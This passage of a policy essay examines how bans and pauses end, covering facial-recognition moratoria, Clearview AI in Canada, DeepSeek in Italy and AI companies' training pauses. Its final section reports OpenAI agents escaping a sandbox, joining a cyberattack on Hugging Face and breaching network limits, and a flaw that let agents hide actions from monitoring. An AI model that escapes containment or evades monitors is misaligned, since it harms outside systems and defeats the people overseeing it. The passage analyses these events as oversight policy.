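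Explaining an extension is a small burden, even for a company. In 2021 Amazon could have named the rules it was waiting for, said whether the halt covered federal agencies, and set a date to review the decision. This would have let outsiders see whether the FBI and Marshals projects fell within the halt and given Congress a specific proposal to consider, without returning Rekognition to police any sooner.

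## Lapse and quiet reversal

Amazon and Italy extended their halts on facial recognition past the first end dates. Other halts were lifted without a finding that the original danger was gone, and some of these reversals were made publicly, even by recorded vote.

In a *lapse*, the suspension expires and the activity becomes lawful again without anyone deciding that it should. In an *amendment*, a legislature does decide, but for reasons such as rising crime, which concern the activity's benefits and not its danger. In *changed practice*, a company or public body resumes something close to what it had stopped without formally withdrawing its promise or rule. To decide openly that the danger has passed, someone would have to name the danger, cite evidence about it and answer for the conclusion if it proved wrong.

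### California's lapse

California passed Assembly Bill 1215, written by Assemblymember Phil Ting, in October 2019. Police had adopted body cameras partly so the public could hold officers to account, and legislators feared facial recognition would turn the cameras into surveillance devices. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) barred police from using any biometric surveillance system with an officer's camera or its footage. It also barred officers from asking another agency or a company to do it for them, and let anyone sue to stop a violation.

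The legislature justified the ban by saying that facial recognition had repeatedly misidentified women, young people and people of color, and would let police track people without their consent. It also said the technology might discourage free speech in public and keep crime victims from going to the police. The final clause repealed the ban on January 1, 2023, and required no study, accuracy test or vote before then. Ting later wrote that the bill had passed only as a three-year moratorium, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1814* (2024), an analysis of one of his later bills.

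In February 2022, Senator Steven Bradford proposed extending the ban indefinitely (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1038*, 2022). Committee staff had found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered the police. The bill failed on May 26, with 19 senators voting for it and nine against (FastDemocracy, *SB 1038*, 2022). It needed a majority of all forty senators, so it fell two votes short, and not voting had the same effect as voting no. According to Wu's *California at Crossroads Over Policing and Facial Recognition* (2023), the police had opposed the bill, and some lawmakers who had supported a three-year ban would not support a permanent one.

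After the lapse, legislators tried both to restore the ban and to regulate the technology instead.

| Bill | What it would have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1034 (2023) | Restored the body camera ban, at first until 2034 and after amendment until 2027 | Passed the Assembly 41–17; shelved in the Senate in September 2023 |
| AB 642 (2023) | Allowed police facial recognition with a 98% accuracy score, written policies and annual reports | Stalled in an Assembly committee |
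| AB 1814 (2024) | Stopped police from arresting or searching anyone solely because of a match | Passed the Assembly 70–0; died in a Senate committee in August 2024 |

None of them replaced the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *California Weighs Limits Again on Police Facial-Recognition Use* (July 2024) reported that the state had no rules on police use, although San Francisco, Oakland and several other cities had their own bans.

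Police groups fought the ban, and civil liberties groups fought the conditions. In *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024) wrote that the ACLU had opposed AB 1814 because the technology was in a legal grey area and a weak law would have given it the legislature's approval. The position is coherent, but it left Californians without either the ban the ACLU wanted or the modest protection it had helped to defeat.

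The lapse may have changed little in practice at first. Axon, the most prominent maker of body cameras, had rejected facial recognition for its products because of possible errors and abuse, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023). From January 2023, the main obstacle was therefore Axon's own policy, which the company could change on its own.

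### Virginia's amendment

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police, but not the State Police, from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorized it. Government Technology reported that the final version passed the House 99–1 and the Senate unanimously. The ban had no expiry date, but the law set conditions for any authorizing statute. The Code of Virginia's section on campus police, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, required such a statute to keep the technology under the police department's exclusive control and its data accessible only with a warrant.

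Virginia lawmakers voted in March 2022 to lift the state's blanket ban on facial recognition, eight months after it took effect, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reported that members of both parties regarded the 2021 law as temporary. The Security Industry Association argued in *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022) that rules could limit misuse while letting police investigate crimes, fight human trafficking and help people in need. Wu links the retreat from such bans across the country to growing public attention to crime.

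In the ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), six organizations replied that police used facial recognition disproportionately in Black and Brown communities, and that vendors' test data should not reassure anyone. All the senators in the Legislative Black Caucus still voted for the bill, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

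The new law allowed fourteen uses, including identifying suspects, missing people and the dead. It attached several conditions:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, must have tested the software. The algorithm needed a score of at least 98% true positives and minimal differences by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.
- Police could not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant.
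- Departments had to publish their policies and report each year on their searches, including the demographics of the people they searched for.
- An operator who broke the rules committed a misdemeanor.

State officials did some work to administer these conditions. In June 2025 the purchasing division was still issuing police a standard for approved algorithms, the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025). But the legislature had replaced its original conditions for ending the ban instead of meeting them. The 2022 law dropped the earlier requirements for exclusive control and warrants, and even let police place a suspect's image in a company's database for a permitted search.

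The permission was also temporary and expired on July 1, 2026. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a guide for police and prosecutors from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, lists no act extending it. By mid-July the state code again contained the 2021 ban for campus police. The same two acts governed local police, so the ban seems to have returned for them as well. The State Police may have more freedom than before, because the ban had never applied to them and the section of the Code of Virginia that set their accuracy and policy requirements also expired on July 1.

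### Expiry dates that favor resumption

Inaction led to resumed use in California, where the ban had an expiry date, but brought back the ban in Virginia, where the expiry date was on the permission to use the technology. Neither outcome depended on a finding about the technology.

When an activity resumes automatically once its suspension expires, opponents of the suspension have a large advantage. Supporters have to get a renewal bill through committees and both chambers, while opponents need to block it at only one stage. Italy's parliament avoided much of this difficulty by adding its extensions to a decree that covered many other deadlines. Supporters in California needed a separate bill, which fell two votes short.

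Supporters of a ban also have trouble producing evidence for renewing it. If the ban works, the banned use causes no wrongful arrests for them to cite, and opponents can point to the absence of harm as a reason to let the ban end. The police similarly can't show which crimes they would have solved with the banned tool, but they don't have to, because the ban ends unless it is renewed.

Even so, a legislature may have good reason to accept such a date. Ting could not have passed AB 1215 without one, and the bill's supporters preferred three years of protection to a permanent ban that failed. A date also prevents restrictions based on old evidence from lasting forever. The Assembly's privacy committee shortened the proposed renewal from ten years to three so that legislators could reconsider a fast-changing technology.

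AB 1215 was weak because it didn't require anyone to review the ban before it ended. Virginia's 2022 law handled this better. It directed the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services to analyze what police departments had published about their use of facial recognition and to make recommendations by November 2025. The department did so in its *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025). That gave legislators a session to act on the results, although the law didn't require them to accept or reject anything before the permission expired.

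### Use in New Orleans after the amendment

The New Orleans city council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, it allowed the police to use the technology to investigate such crimes. The mayor and the police had asked for the change to help solve cases, not because the software had passed a new test. Officers were to send an image of a suspect to trained examiners at a state-run center, treat any match as a lead and report their use of the technology to the council.

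The first reports suggest that the police seldom used the tool after regaining it. Politico reviewed the requests from October 2022 to August 2023 and found that most had failed to identify a suspect and that nearly all concerned Black people.

In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras run by a non-profit, Project NOLA. The cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and sent any matches to officers' phones. The newspaper linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests since early 2023, none of which the police had included in their reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April while the department reviewed whether they complied with the ordinance.

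New Orleans had two reversals. The council openly amended its ban, and then police practice went well beyond the amendment without a vote. The reporting requirement failed because the police decided what to report. This problem was foreseeable from cases in California. The Los Angeles police had used facial recognition nearly 30,000 times since 2009 while at times denying that they used it, and San Francisco officers may have avoided their city's ban by having another agency run a search. AB 1215 at least prohibited that kind of outsourcing.

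### IBM's return

On June 8, 2020, two days before Amazon announced its own halt, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, objected to using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, and called for a national debate about whether the police should use it at all. IBM gave no date or condition for a return, so many people took the letter to mean that it had left the business permanently.

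In August 2023, The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government to develop a biometrics platform that would let police and immigration officers compare a face with a database of photographs.

IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. It said the platform was not a general-purpose product and was not for mass surveillance. The platform could not take in video, which a system would normally need to pick out faces in a crowd. Amnesty International rejected the distinction and argued that any system for matching one face against many is incompatible with human rights.

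IBM kept its word on a literal reading, because a system built for one government is not general-purpose software. But IBM had named racial profiling as one of the dangers in 2020, and a system can contribute to it without live video. Police can search a database for a match to a suspect's photograph and arrest the wrong person. IBM did not claim that this danger had gone. It relied on the limits of its promise, so the contract is a quiet reversal only if the promise covered police identification. AI companies' commitments to pause development raise the same difficulty, because a company can rewrite or reinterpret its own words.

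### If accuracy improves during a halt

The technology may have improved by the time a halt ends without a formal finding. NIST's tests show large gains in accuracy, and Ting cited the technology's value in solving cases when he moved from a ban to regulation. It would be odd to call the end of a halt a failure if it had protected people from bad software until good software arrived.

One way to tell a success from a reversal is to ask whether the halt would have continued if the evidence had been worse. California's halt would have ended anyway, because the legislature had set the end date in 2019, so its lapse was a quiet reversal regardless of what the software could do by then. In April 2023, less than four months after the lapse, the Assembly's privacy committee concluded that the technology did not appear ready even for restricted police use.

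The two California committees' analyses record the main evidence that each side used.

| Evidence | Who used it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 best algorithms were over 99.5% accurate for Black and white men and women in NIST's tests | The Security Industry Association, in support of regulated use | How they perform on poor images |
| Error rates reached 100% when the wearer of a body camera was moving | The Assembly committee, in support of the ban | Whether newer cameras and software do better than those in this 2020 study |
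| Police had wrongly arrested people at least seven times by mid-2024 | Oakland Privacy, against AB 1814 | How many searches led to no such error |
| Police had identified murderers and trafficking victims | The California Police Chiefs Association, in support of AB 1814 | Whether they needed body cameras to do it |

The first two results can both be true. Clare Garvie, an expert on police use of facial recognition, points out that NIST tests clear images, whereas police often search with blurry or distant ones. Body cameras add movement and a wide-angle lens that distorts faces. So a test score from good photographs is weak evidence for ending a ban that applied only to body cameras. A better test would have used footage from officers on patrol, and AB 1215 could have required one before the ban expired.

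Worse evidence would have mattered more in Virginia, because software with a true positive rate below 98% stayed off limits. But that rate only measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. If the person is missing, the software may still return someone who looks similar, and the law set no separate limit on such false matches. Lawmakers also acted only eight months after the ban took effect, so a change in their priorities probably explains the amendment better than a change in the software. The amendment was partly a lifting, since it tied renewed use to evidence of accuracy, but lawmakers did not find that the dangers of surveillance had passed.

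The wrongful arrests point to problems with police conduct as well as software. Robert Williams, a Black man, was jailed over a theft from a store he had not visited since 2014. The document reporting the match included a warning, in capital letters, that it was not probable cause for an arrest. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle add that almost all the known wrongful arrests happened in places that already required more than a match. More accurate software would make such arrests rarer, but it would not make officers check a lead before acting on it.

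Greater accuracy would also address only one of the reasons for AB 1215. Error-free software would be better at tracking people without their consent. Carmen-Nicole Cox of ACLU California Action told Wu that even perfectly accurate software would still chill free speech. Those who shared this concern had no reason to accept any test score as grounds for ending the ban.

Even legislators who cared mainly about errors disagreed on how many were tolerable. Ting proposed a score of 98%. Reginald Jones-Sawyer, who chaired the Assembly's public safety committee, considered one misidentified person "one person too many". AB 1215 had set no threshold, so after the ban ended the legislature was still arguing over what would count as safe.

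## When the company leaves the market

A company that can't or won't meet a regulator's conditions can leave the market. It may leave one country and carry on elsewhere, as the facial recognition company Clearview AI did in Canada in 2020, or close a line of business, as General Motors did with its robotaxis. A company may also tell the regulator that local law does not apply to it and keep serving local users over the internet, as DeepSeek did in Italy. This can look like an exit if the company also withdraws something visible, such as an app, but it has not left the market because it still has its users.

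### Clearview AI in Canada

Clearview, a US company, copies photographs of faces from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube without asking the people pictured. Its software turns each face into a *vector*, 512 data points that describe it. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, Clearview returns matching photographs and links to the pages where it found them.

In February 2020, after press reports that Canadian police were using Clearview AI, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation. Their report, *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021), reported that the company's database held more than three billion images. Police forces and other organizations across Canada had 48 accounts and had run thousands of searches, but only the RCMP, the national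 police force, had paid for the service.

Clearview cut off all its Canadian users except the RCMP in March 2020. On July 6, the privacy commissioners announced that Clearview would stop offering facial recognition in Canada and had suspended the RCMP's contract indefinitely (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Clearview AI ceases offering its facial recognition technology in Canada*, 2020). Nobody had yet ordered it to do so. The commissioners kept the investigation open, partly because they had not settled whether Clearview must delete the images it already had.

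In February 2021 the commissioners found that Clearview should have obtained people's consent and had never tried to. They also found that consent would not have been enough, because a private company had no appropriate purpose for identifying people on this scale. OpenAI had been able to return to Italy by adding new notices and forms, but similar changes would not have made Clearview's service acceptable in Canada. The commissioners made three demands, which British Columbia's commissioner turned into an order that December.

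| What the commissioners demanded | Clearview's response | British Columbia's order, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop offering the service in Canada, and confirm that it would not return | Had already left; was "prepared to consider" staying out for two more years | Do not offer the service in the province using residents' images taken without consent |
| Stop collecting and using images of people in Canada | Offered to try to limit collection while the commissioners suspended their investigation | Make best efforts to stop |
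| Delete the images and vectors it already had | Made no offer | Make best efforts to delete them |

In return for staying away, Clearview wanted the commissioners to suspend the investigation and not publish their report. They refused, partly because they wanted other companies with similar plans to know their conclusions. The offer was also poor because Clearview had not committed to anything, and after two years it could have returned with a larger database and no findings against it.

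According to *Order P21-08* by the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, the commissioners wrote to Clearview in April 2021 to ask what it intended to do. The company confirmed that it no longer served Canadian clients. It called the other demands unjustified and said it could not carry them out anyway. The federal commissioner had no power to order compliance, so the binding orders came from the three provinces.

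### Whether Clearview could delete the images

Clearview had some grounds for saying that deletion was impossible. Its software collects faces regardless of where people live, and the company does not record which country an image comes from, so it had no simple way to pick out the Canadians.

In an Illinois lawsuit, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting images of state residents' faces and to keep clients' searches from examining those it already had. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not do the same there, and did not explain why. The Illinois measures make it hard to believe that the company could do nothing, though they don't prove that it could find and delete every image of a British Columbian, since blocking a search leaves the data in place.

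Cost may better explain why Clearview left Canada rather than delete data. It had one paying client there, so it gave up little by leaving. Deletion would shrink the database it sells everywhere else, and every other country could ask for the same. In its British case, Clearview has argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A company in that position would leave many small markets before deleting data.

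### The Canadian court rulings

Clearview challenged all three provincial orders. It lost in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in December 2024, and the province's Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal on February 18, 2026. Iyer (2026) wrote the court's reasons in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*.

The company argued that a province can regulate a business only while it is active there. Otherwise, it said, a firm that once offered a free trial would be subject to the province's law forever, and could never leave a place whose rules had become unfavourable. This worry is reasonable for a company that has really left. The court replied that a regulator can still make orders about what a company did before it left, including orders that restrict its future conduct. An Alberta judge had reasoned in 2025 that the rule of law would mean little if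 a company could escape an investigation by leaving.

The court also found that Clearview had not fully left British Columbia. It had stopped selling there in July 2020 but kept collecting images of faces from all over the world, including the province, and by 2023 it had 30 billion images. Clearview had said it could not exclude British Columbia from its collection, which the court took as evidence that access to the province was essential to the business.

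Clearview argued that the ban on serving clients in British Columbia was unnecessary because it had no clients there. The court answered that, on the evidence before the commissioner, Clearview's departure was temporary and the investigation had probably caused it. The ban has no practical effect on Clearview if it intends to stay away, but without the ban it could return at any time.

Clearview's last objection was that "best efforts" was too vague to enforce. The court accepted the wording because it requires Clearview to work with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it can do. The commissioner therefore has to verify this, but he will depend heavily on what the company tells him about its own database.

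In April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal. The docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision by early June. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the surface* lists rulings on the merits from Alberta and British Columbia but none from Quebec. There is no sign that Clearview has deleted the Canadian images, more than five years after the commissioners told it to.

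### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on January 15, 2025, and within two weeks it topped the download charts. On January 28 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the app what personal data they collected, where they got it, why and on what legal basis they used it, and whether they stored it on servers in China. The Garante's *IA* announced these questions. The companies had 20 days to answer.

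DeepSeek removed its app from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, told ANSA (2025) that he did not know whether the app's disappearance "was down to us or not". The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records DeepSeek's reply that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that the GDPR did not apply to its handling of personal data.

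The reply did not fit the facts. The Italian Competition Authority later recorded that people in Italy had been able to use DeepSeek's web version since November 2023. When the Garante checked on January 30, the app was gone but the website still worked. DeepSeek had limited new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks, but existing users could still log in. The Garante concluded that the GDPR applied because it covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it.

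The Garante ordered DeepSeek that day to stop processing the data of people in Italy. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. The company kept users' data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the GDPR's security rules, and it had not appointed a representative in the EU.

The order is difficult to classify as temporary or permanent. The Garante issued it urgently during its investigation and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end. Yet it called the restriction "definitive", set no expiry date and listed no steps that would end it. DeepSeek could infer some remedies from the faults, such as translating the policy and appointing a representative, but it had no assurance that these would be enough. OpenAI had obtained its list of remedies through talks with the Garante, but talks had little point while DeepSeek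 denied that it had to comply. DeepSeek's app soon returned in South Korea, where the company admitted fault.

People in Italy could therefore still use DeepSeek after it left the Italian app stores. Removing the app kept new users from installing it on their phones, but the conversations of people who already had accounts could still go to servers in China. DeepSeek also publishes its models openly, so other companies can run them and offer them to Italians. This is less of a privacy concern, because a copy running on an Italian server need not send anything to DeepSeek.

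### DeepSeek's commitments on false answers

DeepSeek was more cooperative with another Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating whether the company gave users enough warning about *hallucinations*, false or misleading statements that an AI model generates. On December 16 the authority closed the case by accepting commitments from DeepSeek, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported that the commitments are binding.

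DeepSeek promised to translate its terms of use into Italian, place a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, and tell people before they register that answers may be unreliable. It also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, though the Italian competition authority accepted that current technology can't prevent them entirely. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reported that the company had to submit a progress report within 120 days. If it did not make the changes in that time, the authority could reopen the case and fine it up to €10 million. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on April 30 that the companies it had investigated, including DeepSeek, had added the warnings. It did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law.

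These commitments don't affect the Garante's order, which does not appear to have been lifted. Italians who open DeepSeek's website should now see a warning in Italian, even though the privacy regulator told the service in January 2025 to stop processing their data. Adapting the chatbot for Italian users is also hard to reconcile with the statement that the company had not entered the Italian market.

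The most likely reason for the difference is that the regulators wanted different things. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told The Star that changes to the interface and terms are fairly easy, whereas technical improvements are "harder to guarantee". DeepSeek promised specific text and a general effort to improve the technology. To satisfy the Garante, it might have had to change where it stores its users' data. A company can comply with one regulator while defying another in the same country, so continued access to its service is weak evidence that it has accepted local law.

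### When exit ends the harm

Exit helps a regulator most when the company has to be present to cause the harm. The clearest example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit. California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in October 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and told the company what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise's driverless service was still off California's roads in December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business because of the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Cruise could not serve Californians from abroad, so the end of the business also ended the danger its robotaxis posed to pedestrians there, though the state never had to decide whether Cruise had become safe enough to return.

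By the same reasoning, Clearview's exit was a partial success. A Canadian police force that cannot search the database cannot arrest someone because of a false match in it. The exit also came 17 months before the provincial orders, and the federal commissioner could not have forced it. By leaving, Clearview did what the commissioners' first demand asked, except that it would not promise to stay away.

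The company's exit did not address the harm from collecting the images. Foreign clients can still use the database to identify Canadians, who have no more control over their photographs than before. The exit alone also does not stop a Canadian officer from asking a colleague abroad to run a search. California prohibited this kind of outsourcing in its ban on facial recognition with body cameras.

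A regulator that wants a safer product will be disappointed if the company leaves, even if that ends the danger. Italians would have lost a useful service if OpenAI had left in 2023 instead of changing ChatGPT. The Canadian commissioners saw no such loss because they objected to the service itself.

Exit also makes the remaining remedies harder to obtain. A company that has left has no local sales to protect, and may have no local staff or property either. The regulator can still fine the company or go to court, but can no longer offer a return to the market in exchange for deletion. Clearview had left before the commissioners made their demands, so they could not offer that bargain. Letting the service return would also have contradicted their finding that its purpose was inappropriate.

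## Pauses that AI companies impose on themselves

Clearview left Canada before any regulator ordered it to. AI companies have also halted their own development work without an order. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model until January 2027 at the earliest. In each case the company decides what condition it must meet to resume, whether it has met that condition and when to restart.

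### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing *agents*, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Thousands of the agents escaped, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

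OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then restarted this work piece by piece, as each part met new controls. In late July it also began a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or customer-facing products.

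Meanwhile, on August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that threshold while it worked out further safeguards, and that it had never before paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The slowdown had two triggers, and OpenAI did not say which conditions went with which.

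OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company added:

- stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet;
- continuous attacks on its own systems, increasingly by AI, to find weak points;
- monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tool-based tests for models above a certain capability, at a cost of roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored;
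- more training against deception and cheating, at more stages of the process.

The monitoring includes its own small suspension procedure. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The public learned of the two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, although the company had described the pause in the past tense. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the White House earlier about one part of the slowdown, the plan to delay Astra. OpenAI reported no outside check before it resumed training, and said only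 that it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed.

The rest of the slowdown has no clear end. On August 18, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs produced more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it does not appear to have announced when that run went ahead. Many tasks involving Astra also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

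OpenAI began releasing Astra within about a month of holding it back. When it delayed the model, it said it would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The release had begun by September 8, and Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated as posing a critical cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework allowed for an eventual release, since it called for a pause to develop safeguards rather than a permanent halt, but OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were good enough.

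### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, another agent got onto the internet. It was training on a search task and was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and on September 25 it disclosed the incident and announced a wider pause.

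OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the services OpenAI sells to software developers continued as usual.

OpenAI described the condition for resuming in two ways. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes a statement that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Outsiders could not check this, because it depends on the company's own confidence. The technical report on the incident set a more precise condition: OpenAI had to validate that the gap was closed and carry out more *red-teaming*, meaning deliberate attempts to break through its own defences. An outsider with access could check whether OpenAI had done both, but the condition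 did not specify what the red-teaming results had to show.

The August safeguards partly failed in this incident. OpenAI's *safety case*, its structured argument that the training was safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did catch the breach. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (千龙网, 2026) reports that the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. Kahn concludes that the improvements OpenAI made after the July attack were insufficient, which is right about the barriers but too harsh on the monitoring.

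Training resumed on October 1, six days after OpenAI announced the pause. By then OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its training environment. After July it had cut most outside connections but kept some for logging, measurement and identity checks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and informed its suppliers. Repairing only the September gap would have left many similar ones open.

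OpenAI did not lift every restriction. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, and will continue to do so until it decides its safeguards are strong enough. The agent that caused the pause was already supposed to be offline. OpenAI also chose not to restart the affected run. The agent had broken out even though that run already penalized it for doing so, so OpenAI planned to begin a new run with more training against such behaviour.

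OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on its September statement would have assumed that the pause was still in force. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that during the red-teaming OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some details, because publishing the flaw before a fix was available would have been dangerous. But it could have announced the restart on October 1 without mentioning Brotli.

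No outsider is known to have checked the repairs before the restart. The closest thing to an outside check was a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when the findings were published on October 22. Even verified fixes would not have shown whether the network gap was closed, because the review covered monitoring. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but there is no sign that it gave any of them a say in when training resumed.

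Three days before the restart, OpenAI set itself a higher standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a long-term goal. OpenAI does not appear to have published such documentation for the runs it resumed on October 1. Publishing it, with details of unpatched flaws removed, would have helped others judge the restart.

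The second pause counts as lifted rather than quietly reversed, because OpenAI had the power to decide and reported that it had dealt with the reason for the halt. OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's halt was different because no incident prompted it. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect the company's *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

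Anthropic's delay in training its latest AI model will last until at least January, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This condition makes the delay better designed than Amazon's original halt on police use of Rekognition, which had only an end date. But Anthropic has not published the standard it wants to reach, so others can't hold the company to it.

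Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much has stopped. Companies do not pretrain frontier models continuously. After pretraining one, they spend weeks or months on later stages of training. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached such a gap and called it a pause. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. That risk offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against presenting a schedule Anthropic would have followed anyway as a pause, since few employees may know what the schedule would otherwise have been.

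At the same time, Amodei also announced that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this is an experiment. Amodei presents it as a small first step towards preventing full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait lasts 14 days regardless of what Anthropic learns about the model in that time. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

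Lotz also lists paused model launches among Anthropic's voluntary measures. Holding back a release, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model internally, which may speed up development of the next one. The 14-day wait addresses internal use, but only briefly.

### How much time the two measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long Anthropic's two measures would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the estimates, which are medians from a model with a wide range of possible outcomes.

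| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive | Other research and development continues |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work | Anthropic keeps the wait throughout *takeoff*, the period of rapidly accelerating progress |

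The first estimate is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working while pretraining is paused. They can test new methods and improve existing models, presumably using some of the computing power that pretraining would have taken. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a delay several times as long would be far less than six weeks.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because each new model would start contributing to research two weeks late, and the delays would add up. The estimate may still be too high. For the longer waiting periods that Amodei wants in law, the group assumed that the rule would cover every incremental improvement to a model. If it made the same assumption here, the real effect would be smaller, because Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier. The company has also called the wait an experiment and could end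 it well before takeoff is over.

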